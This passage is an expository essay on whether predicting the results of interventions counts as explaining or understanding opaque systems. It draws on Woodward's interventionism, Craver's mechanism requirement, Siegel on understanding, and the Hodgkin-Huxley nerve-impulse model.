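# Functional and mechanistic grounding: when predictive success counts as understanding in opaque systems

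## What do functional and mechanistic grounding mean?

Functional grounding and mechanistic grounding are two standards for judging an explanation of how something works. An explanation has functional grounding if its causal claims correctly predict what people observe when they intervene on the system. It has mechanistic grounding if it correctly describes the parts of the system and the causal steps that produce the result. The difference matters for opaque systems, whose workings nobody can see or follow, but hardly matters for a bicycle or a door lock, which anyone can inspect. Philosophers of science and AI researchers disagree about whether functional grounding is enough for opaque systems. Their disagreement draws on older work about causation, scientific explanation and understanding.

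### The sealed box

A sealed metal box has a lamp on top and two dials on the front. While the box runs, the dials swing together between low and high, and the lamp is bright whenever they are at high. An operator who has never opened the box has spent a week turning the dials by hand, and can say that the left dial will brighten the lamp and the right dial will have no effect. An electrician has never touched the dials but can draw the wiring. A motor turns both dials. The left dial controls a resistor, which sets the current that heats the lamp's filament. The right dial connects only to the motor. Each dial slips on its shaft, so a person can hold it still without slowing the motor.

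Someone who only watches the box can make observational predictions, that is, predictions of what will appear while the system runs undisturbed. For that purpose either dial will do. An interventional prediction concerns what will happen if somebody sets a variable from outside. The setting itself is an intervention, provided it is independent of whatever normally determines the variable, and the usual notation for it is do(X = x). Suppose the motor spends half its time at high. Then:

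P(lamp bright | right dial high) = 1

P(lamp bright | do(right dial = high)) = 0.5

The 0.5 is simply how often the lamp is bright anyway. For the left dial both probabilities are 1.

Philosophers usually make the point with a barometer, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the needle predicts the storm. If an experimenter sets the needle with a randomising device, the correlation disappears. Setting it by hand is not enough, because an experimenter who checks the air pressure and moves the needle to match will restore the correlation. A doctor who hands out a useless drug may also see patients recover through the placebo effect, which links the doctor's act to the recovery without going through the drug. An intervention therefore has to be "surgical", meaning that any change in the outcome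 comes only through the variable that the experimenter set.

The electrician draws a mechanism, meaning the parts of the system, their activities and their organisation, which together produce the behaviour in question. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives nearly the same minimal definition and adds that one can also picture a mechanism as whatever mediates between inputs and outputs. The current in the box is such a mediator, a variable that lies causally between an input (the left dial) and an outcome (the lamp).

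To the operator, the box is an opaque system, or black box, because its inputs and outputs are visible but its inner causal structure is unknown. A system can also be opaque when its inner structure is visible but too complex to follow. Machine-learned models are often opaque in this way, including emulators, which scientists train to reproduce the output of a physics-based model or an observational record. The operator has what philosophers call a phenomenal model, which describes what goes in, what comes out and what alters the result, but not the causal structure in between.

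Both people could be wrong. The operator's rule may have worked at every setting so far but fail when the battery runs low. A relationship's invariance is its stability under interventions and changes in background conditions, and it comes in degrees. If nobody has opened the box, a different diagram, with a transformer in place of the resistor, might fit every lamp reading ever taken as well as the electrician's does. Evidence underdetermines an explanation when an incompatible one fits it equally well.

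### The two theses

The case for the operator's standard comes from Camilo Chacón Sartori's March 2026 paper, *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*. He had used language models to speed up computer programs and tune a neural network, and he needed a way to score the reasons they gave. He calls an explanation grounded when its causal claims systematically predict how the measurements will change under the interventions they recommend. For example, the explanation that smaller learning steps will stabilise a network's training is grounded if the stability measures improve as predicted when the steps are made smaller.

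He also claims that, for black-box systems, functional grounding "is the *only* grounding we can assess". He argues that scientists already hold climate models to the same standard, since nobody observes the atmosphere directly at every scale and the models count as grounded because their predictions track outcomes.

His wording varies in ways that matter. In one passage he calls an explanation grounded if it tracks the actual causal structure of the domain, as far as the available interventions and observations reveal it, which is close to the electrician's standard. Elsewhere he allows that correct predictions are evidence about the mechanism only when the observable quantities are informative enough, and in an appendix he grants that functional grounding is weaker than identifying the true mechanism. His scoring method can support only this weaker version. His climate comparison is also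 inconsistent. In a footnote he says the models' predictions track outcomes "under intervention", but in the appendix he says only that they track outcomes, which is also true of anyone who forecasts the lamp from the right dial.

Chacón Sartori also offers a measure of how much an opaque system hides, the observability gap:

Gap(C, O) = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

Here C stands for the causal factors that determine the system's behaviour and O for the signals an observer can read. H(C) is the uncertainty about the factors, and the mutual information, I(O; C), is the part of that uncertainty the signals remove. The gap is 1 when the signals are no help and 0 when they settle the state of every factor, and he writes that valid causal inference is possible at 0. But while the box runs undisturbed, its motor, dials and current are all high or all low, so reading either dial removes the one bit of uncertainty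 and the gap is 0. Watching the dials still won't reveal which one drives the lamp. The formula measures how well an observer can read the values of the hidden factors, not which of them causes which.

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience at Washington University in St. Louis, defends the electrician's standard in *When mechanistic models explain*. He argues that a model shows how something actually works only if its components correspond to components in the real mechanism. Reproducing the right outputs from the right inputs is not enough, and describing some mechanism that would produce them yields only a "how-possibly" model. Two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, he points out, but most people do not multiply that way. Ptolemy's circles upon circles give the positions of the planets in the night sky but do not explain why planets move.

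A defender of functional grounding can dismiss Ptolemy's model as a counterexample because nobody was intervening on planets. Snell's law is harder to dismiss because it passes the interventional test. An experimenter can change the angle at which light strikes a surface and use the law to predict the angle at which it travels on. Craver accepts that the law shows how the bending of a particular beam depends on the angle and the materials, but he says it merely describes the phenomenon when the question is why light bends at all as it passes from one medium to another. The two theses therefore lead to different conclusions about the same law.

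Craver's demand applies only to constitutive explanation, which accounts for a behaviour by what goes on inside the system. One can also explain an event by its causal history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smoking, which explains lung cancer even when nobody describes the steps from one to the other. Craver and David Kaplan require that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between them correspond to real causal relations. The model needs some detail about the mechanism, but not every detail, and how much depends on the purpose. Mechanists also rely on interventions, since Craver tests whether one component acts on another by asking whether changing the first would change the second. Craver and Siegel (2024), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*,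 therefore warn against treating mechanistic and interventionist theories of explanation as rivals. The remaining dispute is whether getting the outputs right for given inputs is enough when somebody has asked how the system works.

### Truth, reliance and understanding

Suppose the operator comes to believe that the left dial opens a gas valve and that the lamp is a flame. Every prediction about the dials is still correct, but the belief is false. Chacón Sartori's claim that functional grounding is the only grounding we can assess is a claim about evidence. Even if he is right, there is still a fact about what is in the box, and the operator is wrong about it.

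Whether the operator may rely on the explanation is a separate question. After a week of turning the left dial, the operator is entitled to expect the lamp to brighten, whether or not there is a gas valve. A passer-by who guesses the correct wiring diagram is right but isn't entitled to rely on the guess. How much the operator is entitled to expect depends on the case. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, discuss simulations of social life in which language models play the people. They suggest that checking predictions against outcomes may suffice where researchers have tested a scenario or can test it. For a novel intervention, a plausible mechanism supplies the grounds for accepting or rejecting the output. They also write that phenomenal models cannot test counterfactual scenarios. That is too strong if it covers interventions like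 those already tried, since the operator knows what would happen if someone turned the right dial, despite not knowing the wiring.

Understanding is a grasp of why or how something happens, beyond knowing that it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of knowing that it is raining while knowing very little about why. Understanding usually involves grasping connections, and philosophers dispute what that takes. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* describes a prominent view, with roots in Aristotle, on which we come to understand why an eclipse occurred when we learn its cause. On this view, the operator understands why the lamp has just brightened, because the operator knows that turning up the left dial caused it. Some philosophers would go further and say that handling a system is itself a way of grasping its causal structure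 directly.

The electrician may have a correct explanation and still lack understanding. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) holds that one must also grasp the explanation, and he ties grasp to the ability to recognise instances of the things it mentions. An apprentice who has memorised the wiring diagram but could not pick out a resistor on a workbench would have the explanation but little understanding. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that a feeling of insight is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, so having one would not help the apprentice. Philosophers still disagree about whether understanding has to be true at all (*Understanding in Epistemology*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so even the operator with the gas story is not ruled out by definition.

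Chacón Sartori holds that understanding requires more than grounding. The reasoning must also be coherent, and the agent must act *because of* the explanation, a link that epistemologists call the basing relation. His thesis about grounding could therefore be correct even if the operator understands nothing.

### Other senses of "grounding" and "functional"

In artificial intelligence, "grounding" often refers to the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. A program that manipulates symbols has no bodily contact with what they stand for, so it is unclear how the word "lamp" could mean anything to it. That problem is about meaning, but the operator's words already have meanings, and the issue here is whether the operator's causal claims are sound.

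Metaphysicians also use "grounding" for a relation between facts, in which one fact holds in virtue of another that does not cause it. For example, a box weighs three kilograms because its parts together weigh three kilograms. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld touch on such relations when they mention the view that causation is one kind of metaphysical dependence, alongside relations between parts and wholes or between concepts. Functional and mechanistic grounding, by contrast, are properties of causal explanations.

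"Functional" is the easier word to misread, because Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld contrast it with "mechanistic" but use it in a different sense. For them, a functional explanation refers to a purpose or goal. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit closes (mechanistic) or in order to wake its owner (functional). They count both as causal explanations. Saying that fawns have spots for camouflage, for example, is shorthand for saying that spots hid fawns in the past and that this helped the spots spread.

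Explanations by purpose do resemble the operator's knowledge in being largely independent of mechanism. In one study that Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe, participants read about a plant, the narp, whose speckles come from a particular gene and attract the butterflies that pollinate it. The experimenters asked why narps have speckles, which can be answered by citing either the gene or the pollination, and then introduced other plants that had the same gene or attracted butterflies. Participants who had cited the purpose were less inclined to think that plants with the same gene shared the narp's other features, and more inclined to think that plants that attract butterflies did. Thinking in terms of purpose can also mislead people about how much they know. They tend to overestimate how well they understand the workings of flush toilets and helicopters, and one suggestion is that they mistake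 knowing what a device is for, or how to use it, for knowing its mechanism.

The two conclude from such evidence that functional and mechanistic understanding have importantly different objects. They are more tentative about a stronger thesis, that these are different relations between mind and world. One argument for it is that a purpose gives us a standard for judging the clock, such as how well it wakes its owner, whereas a causal process alone is neither good nor bad at anything. Another is that a purpose places few constraints on the mechanism. We can be satisfied with the explanation that the clock beeped to wake its owner without ever learning whether it is electronic or pneumatic.

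This argument does not easily carry over to the operator as proof that one can understand a thing without knowing its mechanism. Explanations by purpose can work without that knowledge because a goal stays fixed while the means vary. The authors borrow an example from William James, in which Romeo climbs a wall to reach Juliet, while iron filings drawn to a magnet just press against a barrier in their way. An atmosphere has no goal. The operator's rule about the left dial doesn't refer to one either, and nothing returns the lamp to its old behaviour if the wiring changes.

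## Does predicting the result of an intervention amount to explaining it?

On one influential theory, anyone who can soundly predict an event from general laws can also explain it. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, illustrate the theory with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops, because the heat reaches the glass before the mercury and widens the tube. It then rises, because the mercury warms too and expands more than the glass. The laws of how glass and mercury expand, together with the facts about this thermometer, logically imply the drop and the rise. According to the theory, explaining the mercury's movement differs from predicting it only in that a person works through this argument after seeing the movement rather than before.

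Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. Its premises must imply the conclusion, include general laws that the deduction needs, be testable, and be true. They add no separate condition about causes, because on their theory, saying that earlier circumstances caused an event means only that general laws connect circumstances of that kind with events of that kind.

### The barometer and the flagpole

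Suppose that a storm has followed every sharp fall of the barometer in a certain harbour, and always will. From that generalisation and this morning's fall, the harbour master can deduce that a storm is coming. The argument seems to meet all four conditions, and its conclusion is an excellent forecast. But the barometer's fall does not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

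The flagpole example relies on the laws of optics, so a defender of Hempel and Oppenheim can't answer it by saying that no real law is involved. They could say that of needles and storms, because needles stick and barometers break. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. Anyone who knows the pole's height and the sun's angle can deduce the shadow's length, and the deduction explains that length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow, as surveyors do with tall buildings. This deduction is just as valid, but nobody thinks the shadow's length explains the pole's height.

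Hempel was not persuaded by cases of this kind. A law connects the length of a pendulum with the time it takes to swing, and one can infer either from the other. He suspected that people count only the length as explanatory because they can change it at will and the swing time follows. He pointed out that they can also change the swing time at will, by changing the length. But this reply overlooks that shortening the string alters the swing time only by altering the length first, so it doesn't test whether the length depends on the swing time. A fair test would be to take the pendulum to the Moon, where weaker gravity would make it swing more slowly but leave its length unchanged.

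### When two inputs always move together

Suppose the true law for some quantity Y is Y = 2X + Z, and X and Z have been equal in every observation so far. Somebody proposes the rival law Y = 3Z.

| | X | Z | True law: 2X + Z | Rival law: 3Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Observed | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Observed | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Set from outside | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The rival fits every observation exactly, although it does not include X. Holding back half the records and testing the rival on them, the usual safeguard against a bad model, would not reveal the problem. Collecting more records would not help either, as long as X and Z remain equal. Every law of the form Y = aX + (3 − a)Z fits equally well, whatever the value of a. For X = 4 and Z = 0, these laws predict Y = 4a, which could be any number.

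Interventions help only if they vary the two inputs separately. If an experimenter sets both X and Z to 7, the result will be 21, as both laws predict. An explanation can therefore pass some interventional tests and be badly wrong about others, so the claim that it "predicts the results of interventions" means little until somebody says which ones. Emulators trained on inputs that rose and fell together have the same problem.

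### Woodward's account of explanation

In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, the philosopher James Woodward (1997) sets out a theory in which an explanation must show how the outcome would change if something intervened on the factors it cites. A pole's height can therefore help explain the length of its shadow, since shortening the pole shortens the shadow. A barometer reading fails this requirement as an explanation of a storm because moving the needle would not start or stop the storm.

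Everything then depends on what makes an intervention surgical. For an intervention on X that is meant to show whether X affects Y, he sets three conditions:

- The change in X must be due entirely to the intervention.
- If the intervention affects Y, it must do so only through X. It may not act on Y directly, change Y's other causes, or change how those causes act on Y. Mediators between X and Y are exempt, because they belong to the route under test.
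- The intervention must not be correlated with Y's other causes, even by coincidence.

In the sealed box, turning the right dial by hand meets these conditions, but running the motor does not, because it also raises the left dial. A natural process can also count as an intervention if it changes X in a way that meets the conditions.

These conditions use causal language, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this but denies that the circularity is vicious. The operator can test whether the right dial affects the lamp without already knowing the answer, but does need to know that turning the right dial doesn't move the left one. Testing some causal claims therefore requires assuming others. This requirement is easy to meet for a box with two dials, but may be hard to meet for an opaque system with thousands of connected inputs, because the experimenter has to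 know that changing one input doesn't change the rest.

Woodward's main example of a good explanation comes from a physics textbook. A long straight wire carries an even electric charge, and the strength of the field around it is

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per metre, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Physicists derive the formula from Coulomb's law by adding up the contributions of short segments of wire. The derivation satisfies Hempel and Oppenheim, but in Woodward's view it explains for another reason, which is that it answers questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Doubling the charge would double the field, and doubling the distance would halve it. The same method gives the field for a wire that somebody has bent into a circle or replaced with a charged sphere. It also reveals what does not matter, such as whether the wire is copper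 or iron.

The older theory had trouble excluding irrelevant facts from explanations. A man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. We can deduce this outcome from the true generalisation that no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant. But he would not have become pregnant without the pills either, so citing them does not identify anything that would have made a difference.

Woodward holds that answering a range of such questions is both necessary and sufficient for explanation. So a correct generalisation about interventions is explanatory whether or not anyone knows the mechanism. The operator's rule about the left dial explains why the lamp is bright. If a randomised trial establishes that a drug cures a disease, that finding explains why the patients recovered, even if no one knows how the drug works. Mechanists want more detail, but on Woodward's account an explanation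 that lacks it is still an explanation, though a less informative one.

A respectable theory of explanation therefore supports functional grounding, but under that theory not every correct prediction is an explanation. If the operator tells a visitor that the next turn of the dial will brighten the lamp, the visitor can predict that result as well as the operator can. But only the operator knows how the lamp depends on the dial, and so what would have happened if the dial had stayed low.

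### Invariance and explanatory depth

A generalisation can describe this kind of dependence, and so explain, only if it is invariant under at least some interventions on its own variables. Woodward shows that stability under changes in the surroundings is not enough, using the example of a pocket in which every coin is a dime. The generalisation "every coin in this pocket is a dime" stays true whatever the weather does, but dropping a penny into the pocket makes it false, because the penny does not become a dime.

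A generalisation can explain without being invariant under every intervention. A regression equation may correctly give the extra height a plant will gain from a little more water or fertiliser, but fail if someone drowns the plant or heats it to 1,000 degrees. Physical laws have limits too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* compares Hooke's law, on which a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it has been stretched, with Newton's law of gravitation. Hooke's law fails when the spring breaks. Newton's law holds over an enormous range of masses and distances but fails where the effects of general relativity become important. The two laws differ in degree. Woodward argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that a generalisation can still explain even if it has exceptions or holds only for a limited region and period.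 Biology and economics can therefore explain without anything like the laws of physics.

More controversially, Woodward says that a generalisation explains within its range even when nobody knows where the range ends. This seems right for the plant, since gardeners used watering to explain growth long before anyone could say exactly when watering stops working. It is less reassuring for someone relying on an opaque system in new conditions, because a hundred successes inside the range show that the rule explains those hundred cases, but not how close they are to its limit. The operator whose rule fails on a low battery had a real explanation of the lamp's behaviour all week, but couldn't tell that the rule was about to stop applying.

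Because invariance comes in degrees, the quality of an explanation does too. Hitchcock and Woodward, in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, contrast Newton's explanation of the tides with the remark that a car accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal. They accept that the remark explains the acceleration but call such explanations shallow. On their account, one explanation is deeper than another if we can use it to answer more questions about what the outcome depends on.

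A standard comparison is between Galileo's and Newton's accounts of falling bodies. Galileo's law, v = gt, gives the speed of a stone t seconds after its release, with g at about 9.8 metres per second squared, but it doesn't specify what g depends on. In Newton's theory, g equals GM/r², where G is a constant, M is the Earth's mass and r is the distance from its centre. The theory therefore predicts that a stone released one Earth radius above the ground, where r is twice as large, would accelerate at a quarter of the rate, about 2.45 metres per second squared. It also predicts that the stone would accelerate faster if the Earth were heavier. Neither prediction follows from Galileo's law, so Newton's explanation of the same fall is deeper.

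Depth in this sense is different from breadth. A statement that joins Galileo's law to Boyle's law about gases covers more things than either law alone, but it explains a gas's pressure no better than Boyle's law does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the harder case of a set of generalisations about a neural circuit in one kind of animal. If biologists found the same circuit in many other species, the generalisations would cover more animals, but on this account they would explain the original circuit no better. A rule that works on a thousand identical boxes likewise explains each lamp no more deeply than a rule for one box, though the extra boxes may be a good reason to trust it.

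### What interventions on the inputs leave open

Suppose now that the operator of an opaque system can set its input X to any value, and can read both the outcome Y and some internal quantity M. Two structures are possible:

Chain: M = X and Y = 2M

Fork: M = X and Y = 2X

In the chain, X affects Y through M. In the fork, X affects M and Y separately, and M has no effect on Y. Setting X to 3 gives M = 3 and Y = 6 in both. The two also agree for every other value of X, so no experiment on the input can distinguish them. Observing M doesn't help either, because M always equals X.

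Distinguishing the chain from the fork requires an intervention on the mediator, M. If X is 3 and M is held at 0, the chain gives Y = 0 and the fork gives Y = 6. In an electrical version, X might be a dial, M the current in an inner wire and Y the brightness of a lamp. Cutting the wire puts out the lamp in the chain but not in the fork, where the wire leads somewhere else. A random fault that interrupted the current would work equally well, but it would itself count as an intervention under Woodward's conditions.

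The operator who can only set X knows that Y = 2X, which is true in both structures. If the operator adds that X raises Y *by raising M*, that claim may be false, and no test that only varies X can reveal the error. Functional grounding therefore has to be judged claim by claim, because the evidence may support an explanation's claim about what the input does but not its claim about the mechanism. The operator who believed in a gas valve was in this position, and would have been wrong about what would happen if the gas supply were shut off.

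Woodward makes a similar point with a more complicated example, which he takes from a textbook on causal modelling. Two shops can stand in for his abstract variables. Each shop sets its price at its own cost plus half of what the other shop charges:

P = A + 0.5Q

Q = B + 0.5P

Here P and Q are the prices and A and B are the costs. Solving the two equations gives

P = (4A + 2B)/3

Q = (2A + 4B)/3

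An economist might read the solved equations as a rival causal theory, on which the two costs act directly on both prices and neither shop responds to the other. With both costs at 3, both theories predict that both prices will be 6. The theories agree whatever the costs are, so even setting the costs at will would not show which is right. But if the government capped the first shop's price at 2, the second shop would lower its price to 4 if it was responding to the first, and would keep charging 6 if the rival theory was right.

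The two theories also differ in how many of their numbers change when something inside the system changes. If the second shop stops watching the first, only one number changes in the original equations, the 0.5 in front of P, but all four change in the solved equations, because each depended on that link. Woodward expects a correct causal model to resemble a machine whose parts one can alter separately. Among models that fit the same data, at most one will pass this test in full. He writes that being able to represent a system in this way is "a kind of understanding of its behavior", but he does not claim that the parts of every real system can be altered this independently.

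Interventionism offers only a qualified defence of black boxes. It counts a correct rule relating inputs to outputs as an explanation. But it counts a model that also gets the mediators (the variables between input and output) right as a deeper explanation, because that model is correct about all the same interventions and others as well. Someone who can intervene only on the inputs has an explanation but cannot tell which of the deeper explanations is true.

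### Truth conditions and understanding

Most of the interventions relevant to an explanation are never carried out, so the philosopher Stathis Psillos asks what makes claims about their results true. Experiments provide evidence for such claims but don't make them true. Otherwise, there would be no fact about what Y would be with X at 4 and Z at 0 until somebody tried it. Psillos answers that these claims depend on laws of nature for their truth, which would bring back the laws that Woodward had hoped to do without. The question is more pressing because Woodward allows that an explanation may depend on what would happen under physically impossible interventions, which no experiment could test.

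The reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an ordinary scientific explanation is enough. Newton's theory of gravitation explains why a bottle would fall if it were dropped, and we can use that claim without settling any further metaphysical question. This is convincing for the bottle, but the ordinary scientific explanation of the sealed box would be its wiring diagram, which the operator lacks. At a setting no one has tried, a physicist can appeal to a theory that covers the new case, but the operator can only assume that the rule will keep working.

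Gabriel Siegel raises a different difficulty in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*. He accepts the interventionist theory of explanation but rejects the idea, which he finds in several of its defenders, that giving an explanation is the same achievement as providing understanding. He borrows a story from the philosopher David Lewis, in which Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that gets the candidate a job. There the candidate meets a future spouse, and in time they have children and grandchildren. Somebody who knows none of this and hears only that the letter caused the grandchildren to exist is likely to be baffled, even though the statement is true and supports a correct answer about what would have happened without the letter.

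Mentioning the job, the marriage and the children removes the bafflement, but not just any extra information would. Siegel considers a version that says why Lewis wrote the letter, how the post carried it and who on the hiring committee admired him. He counts this as answering as many what-if questions as the version with the marriage, but it doesn't help the listener see how a letter leads to grandchildren. He concludes that all the versions explain, but only the one with the marriage gives understanding. In his view, it adds the state of mind we are in when we see how the events of a story contribute to its ending.

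Siegel is attacking the view of Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that to understand something is to be able to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different. They think a person understands better the more such conclusions the person can draw and the more precise those conclusions are. They add that we judge whether people understand by what they can do, not by looking into their minds. Siegel answers that ability is a sign of understanding, as behaviour is a sign of other mental states, and should not be confused with the understanding itself.

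Siegel's example is less damaging to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski than he suggests. The version with the postal service and the version with the marriage may let a listener answer equally many questions, but not the same ones. Only a listener who has heard about the marriage can say what would have happened if the candidate had taken the job and never met the spouse. That question is about a mediator, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could say that such questions are the ones that count when somebody wants to know how a cause produced its effect. Siegel also describes a version that mentions the same events as the helpful one but says only that the candidate met Y in 1991 and that A and B were born. Because this version is baffling too, he concludes that the listener's state of mind makes the difference. But a listener who has not been told that Y is the spouse, or that A and B are the children, lacks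 the ability to work out what would have happened without the meeting, as well as the understanding.

The objection is stronger against the claim that a correct explanation is enough for understanding. As Siegel notes, the bare statement about the letter and the grandchildren could give understanding to someone who already knew the candidate's life, but not to a stranger. The statement and the dependence it describes are the same for both. Whether people understand therefore depends partly on what they can do with the explanation, and a theory of what makes statements explanatory cannot settle whether they understand.

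Siegel's scientific example is the gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. A student who has memorised it can say that halving the volume at a constant temperature will double the pressure. Siegel thinks that this student can explain the rise in pressure but may not understand it without some picture of molecules striking the walls of the container. He treats a mechanism as a powerful and common source of understanding, but not as a requirement for it in general. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could credit the student with some understanding, and with more once the student can also say what would happen if the molecules moved faster or attracted one another. The operator of the box is in the same position as the student, since on Siegel's view the rule about the left dial explains why the lamp brightened, but an operator who has no idea how the dial brightens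 the lamp does not yet understand why it happened.

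## What does knowing the mechanism add?

Opening the sealed box would give its operator a better explanation of why the left dial brightens the lamp, and might also show when the rule about the dial will fail. Either gain can come without the other. People may understand how a thing works and still be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions, and a partly understood mechanism can mislead anyone who trusts it. The best-studied case for explanation is a model of the nerve impulse, while medicine has long used mechanisms to predict what will happen to patients.

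### A model of the nerve impulse

A nerve impulse travels along a nerve fibre as a brief reversal of the voltage across its membrane. Ions (charged atoms) produce this reversal by crossing the membrane. Sodium ions flow in and raise the voltage, then potassium ions flow out and lower it again. The process is hard to study because the voltage affects how easily ions can cross, and the current they carry changes the voltage in turn.

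Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, modelled the impulse using experiments that broke this loop. They applied a voltage clamp to the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre thick. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* describes how the experimenter suddenly changes the voltage across the membrane and then holds it constant. A feedback circuit holds the voltage by supplying as much current as the membrane passes, so the experimenter can read the membrane's current from the circuit. The clamp is an intervention, do(V = v), because the voltage no longer depends on the flow of ions.

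The clamp also helped settle whether the voltage or the current controls the membrane's permeability to sodium. With less sodium outside the axon, sodium flowed out instead of in. But the sodium current still rose and fell with the same timing, so Hodgkin and Huxley concluded that the voltage controlled the permeability.

Their equation for the current through a patch of membrane has four terms:

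I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L)

I is the total current and V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor with capacitance C. The other three are the currents of potassium, sodium, and a small leak of other ions. Each is a conductance (a measure of how easily the ions cross) multiplied by the difference between the voltage and the level at which those ions have no net flow. The g's are constants, and g_K and g_Na are the membrane's maximum conductances for potassium and sodium.

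The remaining letters, n, m and h, are the gating variables. Each lies between 0 and 1, and together they fix how much of the largest conductance is available at a given moment. They all change according to an equation of the same form, which for n is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where the rates α and β depend only on the voltage. When the voltage rises towards an impulse, m grows quickly and lets sodium in. The variable h shrinks more slowly and shuts the sodium off again, while n grows slowly and lets potassium out. In one axon, n was 0.315 at rest and settled at 0.953 when the clamp shifted the voltage by 100 millivolts. Since the conductance depends on the fourth power of n, tripling n raised the potassium conductance more than eightyfold, from 0.24 to 20 millimhos per square centimetre.

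The equations use a fourth power because the recorded potassium conductance rises with a delay after a shift in voltage but starts to fall at once when the voltage returns to rest. As *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains, the equations suppose that several charged particles must all move into position before ions can cross at a given spot in the membrane. The spot opens only when the last particle is in position, but it closes as soon as any one of them leaves. With four particles, the conductance rises in proportion to (1 − e⁻ᵗ)⁴, which starts slowly, and falls in proportion to e⁻⁴ᵗ, which starts at once.

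Hodgkin and Huxley, however, chose the powers and rates to fit the clamp records, without counting any particles. For each voltage, they found the time constant that best matched the recorded curve and calculated α and β from it. They then plotted the values from several axons against voltage and looked for simple formulas that passed through the points. A fifth or sixth power would have better matched the delay in the rise of potassium conductance, but they decided the improvement did not justify the extra complication. For sodium, they could have used a single variable with a more complicated equation, but they chose two variables, m and h, because these were easier to apply to the data.

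They then used the equations to predict what the axon does when nobody is clamping it, without adjusting anything to fit the new results. The hardest calculation was for a travelling impulse, whose speed they had to guess before they could solve the equations. If the guess was too low, the calculated voltage ran off to infinity in one direction, and if it was too high, in the other. They kept guessing until the voltage came back to rest, which fixed a constant K at 10.47 per millisecond. The speed follows from

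speed = √(Ka / 2RC)

where a is the fibre's radius and R the electrical resistance of its contents. For an axon with a radius of 0.238 millimetres, the predicted speed was 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed in the same axon was 21.2, so the prediction was about 11 per cent too low. The equations also gave roughly the right threshold for firing (6 millivolts, against 8 in the experiments) and the right period after an impulse in which the nerve cannot fire again. They overestimated the exchange of potassium during an impulse, for which their authors had no satisfactory explanation.

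### How much did the equations explain?

This is an outstanding result by the standard of functional grounding, since the equations came from one set of interventions and correctly predicted the effects of others. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the equations' success "is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively imagined. They thought equations of a very different form could have fitted the clamp records and would probably have predicted the impulse just as well.

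They had reason to be careful, because a good fit had misled them before. They had earlier hypothesized that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier molecule. The sodium currents they calculated from this hypothesis agreed reasonably well with those measured 0.2 milliseconds after a change in voltage. But once they knew how slowly the sodium current builds up, the hypothesis also implied a large outward current before the inward one, and the records showed no such outward current.

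They did consider it established that fairly simple changes in permeability, of the kind they had measured, are enough to explain the impulse and the other behaviour they had calculated. They did not know what in the membrane changed. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that none of their papers refers to ion channels, the proteins through which the ions pass.

Craver concludes that the model was a mechanism sketch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sketch names some of the parts and activities but leaves gaps that nobody can yet fill, often hidden by words such as "activate" or "inhibitor". A mechanism schema is also abstract, but scientists can fill in the details. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema because a biologist can supply the sequences and explain what happens at each arrow. In 1952 nobody could explain how a change in voltage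 led to a change in permeability.

The equations only partly meet Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, that the variables of an explanatory model correspond to features of the mechanism. The capacitance is a real property of the membrane, and the sodium and potassium currents are real flows, which the experimenters could separate by replacing the sodium in the sea water with another substance. But no one had identified anything that corresponded to the gating variables. Biologists later found that a typical voltage-gated potassium channel has four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, which fits the fourth power in the potassium equation well. The match for sodium is worse, because its channel has four voltage sensors where the equation has a third power, and the channel's shutting depends partly on its opening, whereas the equations treat m and h as independent.

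Whether the 1952 model provides an explanation therefore depends on the question. Craver and Siegel make this point about the gas law, which helps to explain why a heated balloon popped but not why gases expand when heated. Similarly, the model explains why the voltage shoots up once it passes the threshold, because sodium enters, raises the voltage and so lets in more sodium. It doesn't explain why the membrane lets in more sodium at a higher voltage, since the formula for m only describes that change.

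Knowledge of the channels answers that second question and adds interventions that no one could have derived from the equations. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, plugs the sodium channel from outside. Setting g_Na to zero in the 1952 model represents this block and correctly implies that the nerve will not fire. But a chemist could not have used the model to work out what shape of molecule could have that effect.

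### The case for leaving detail out

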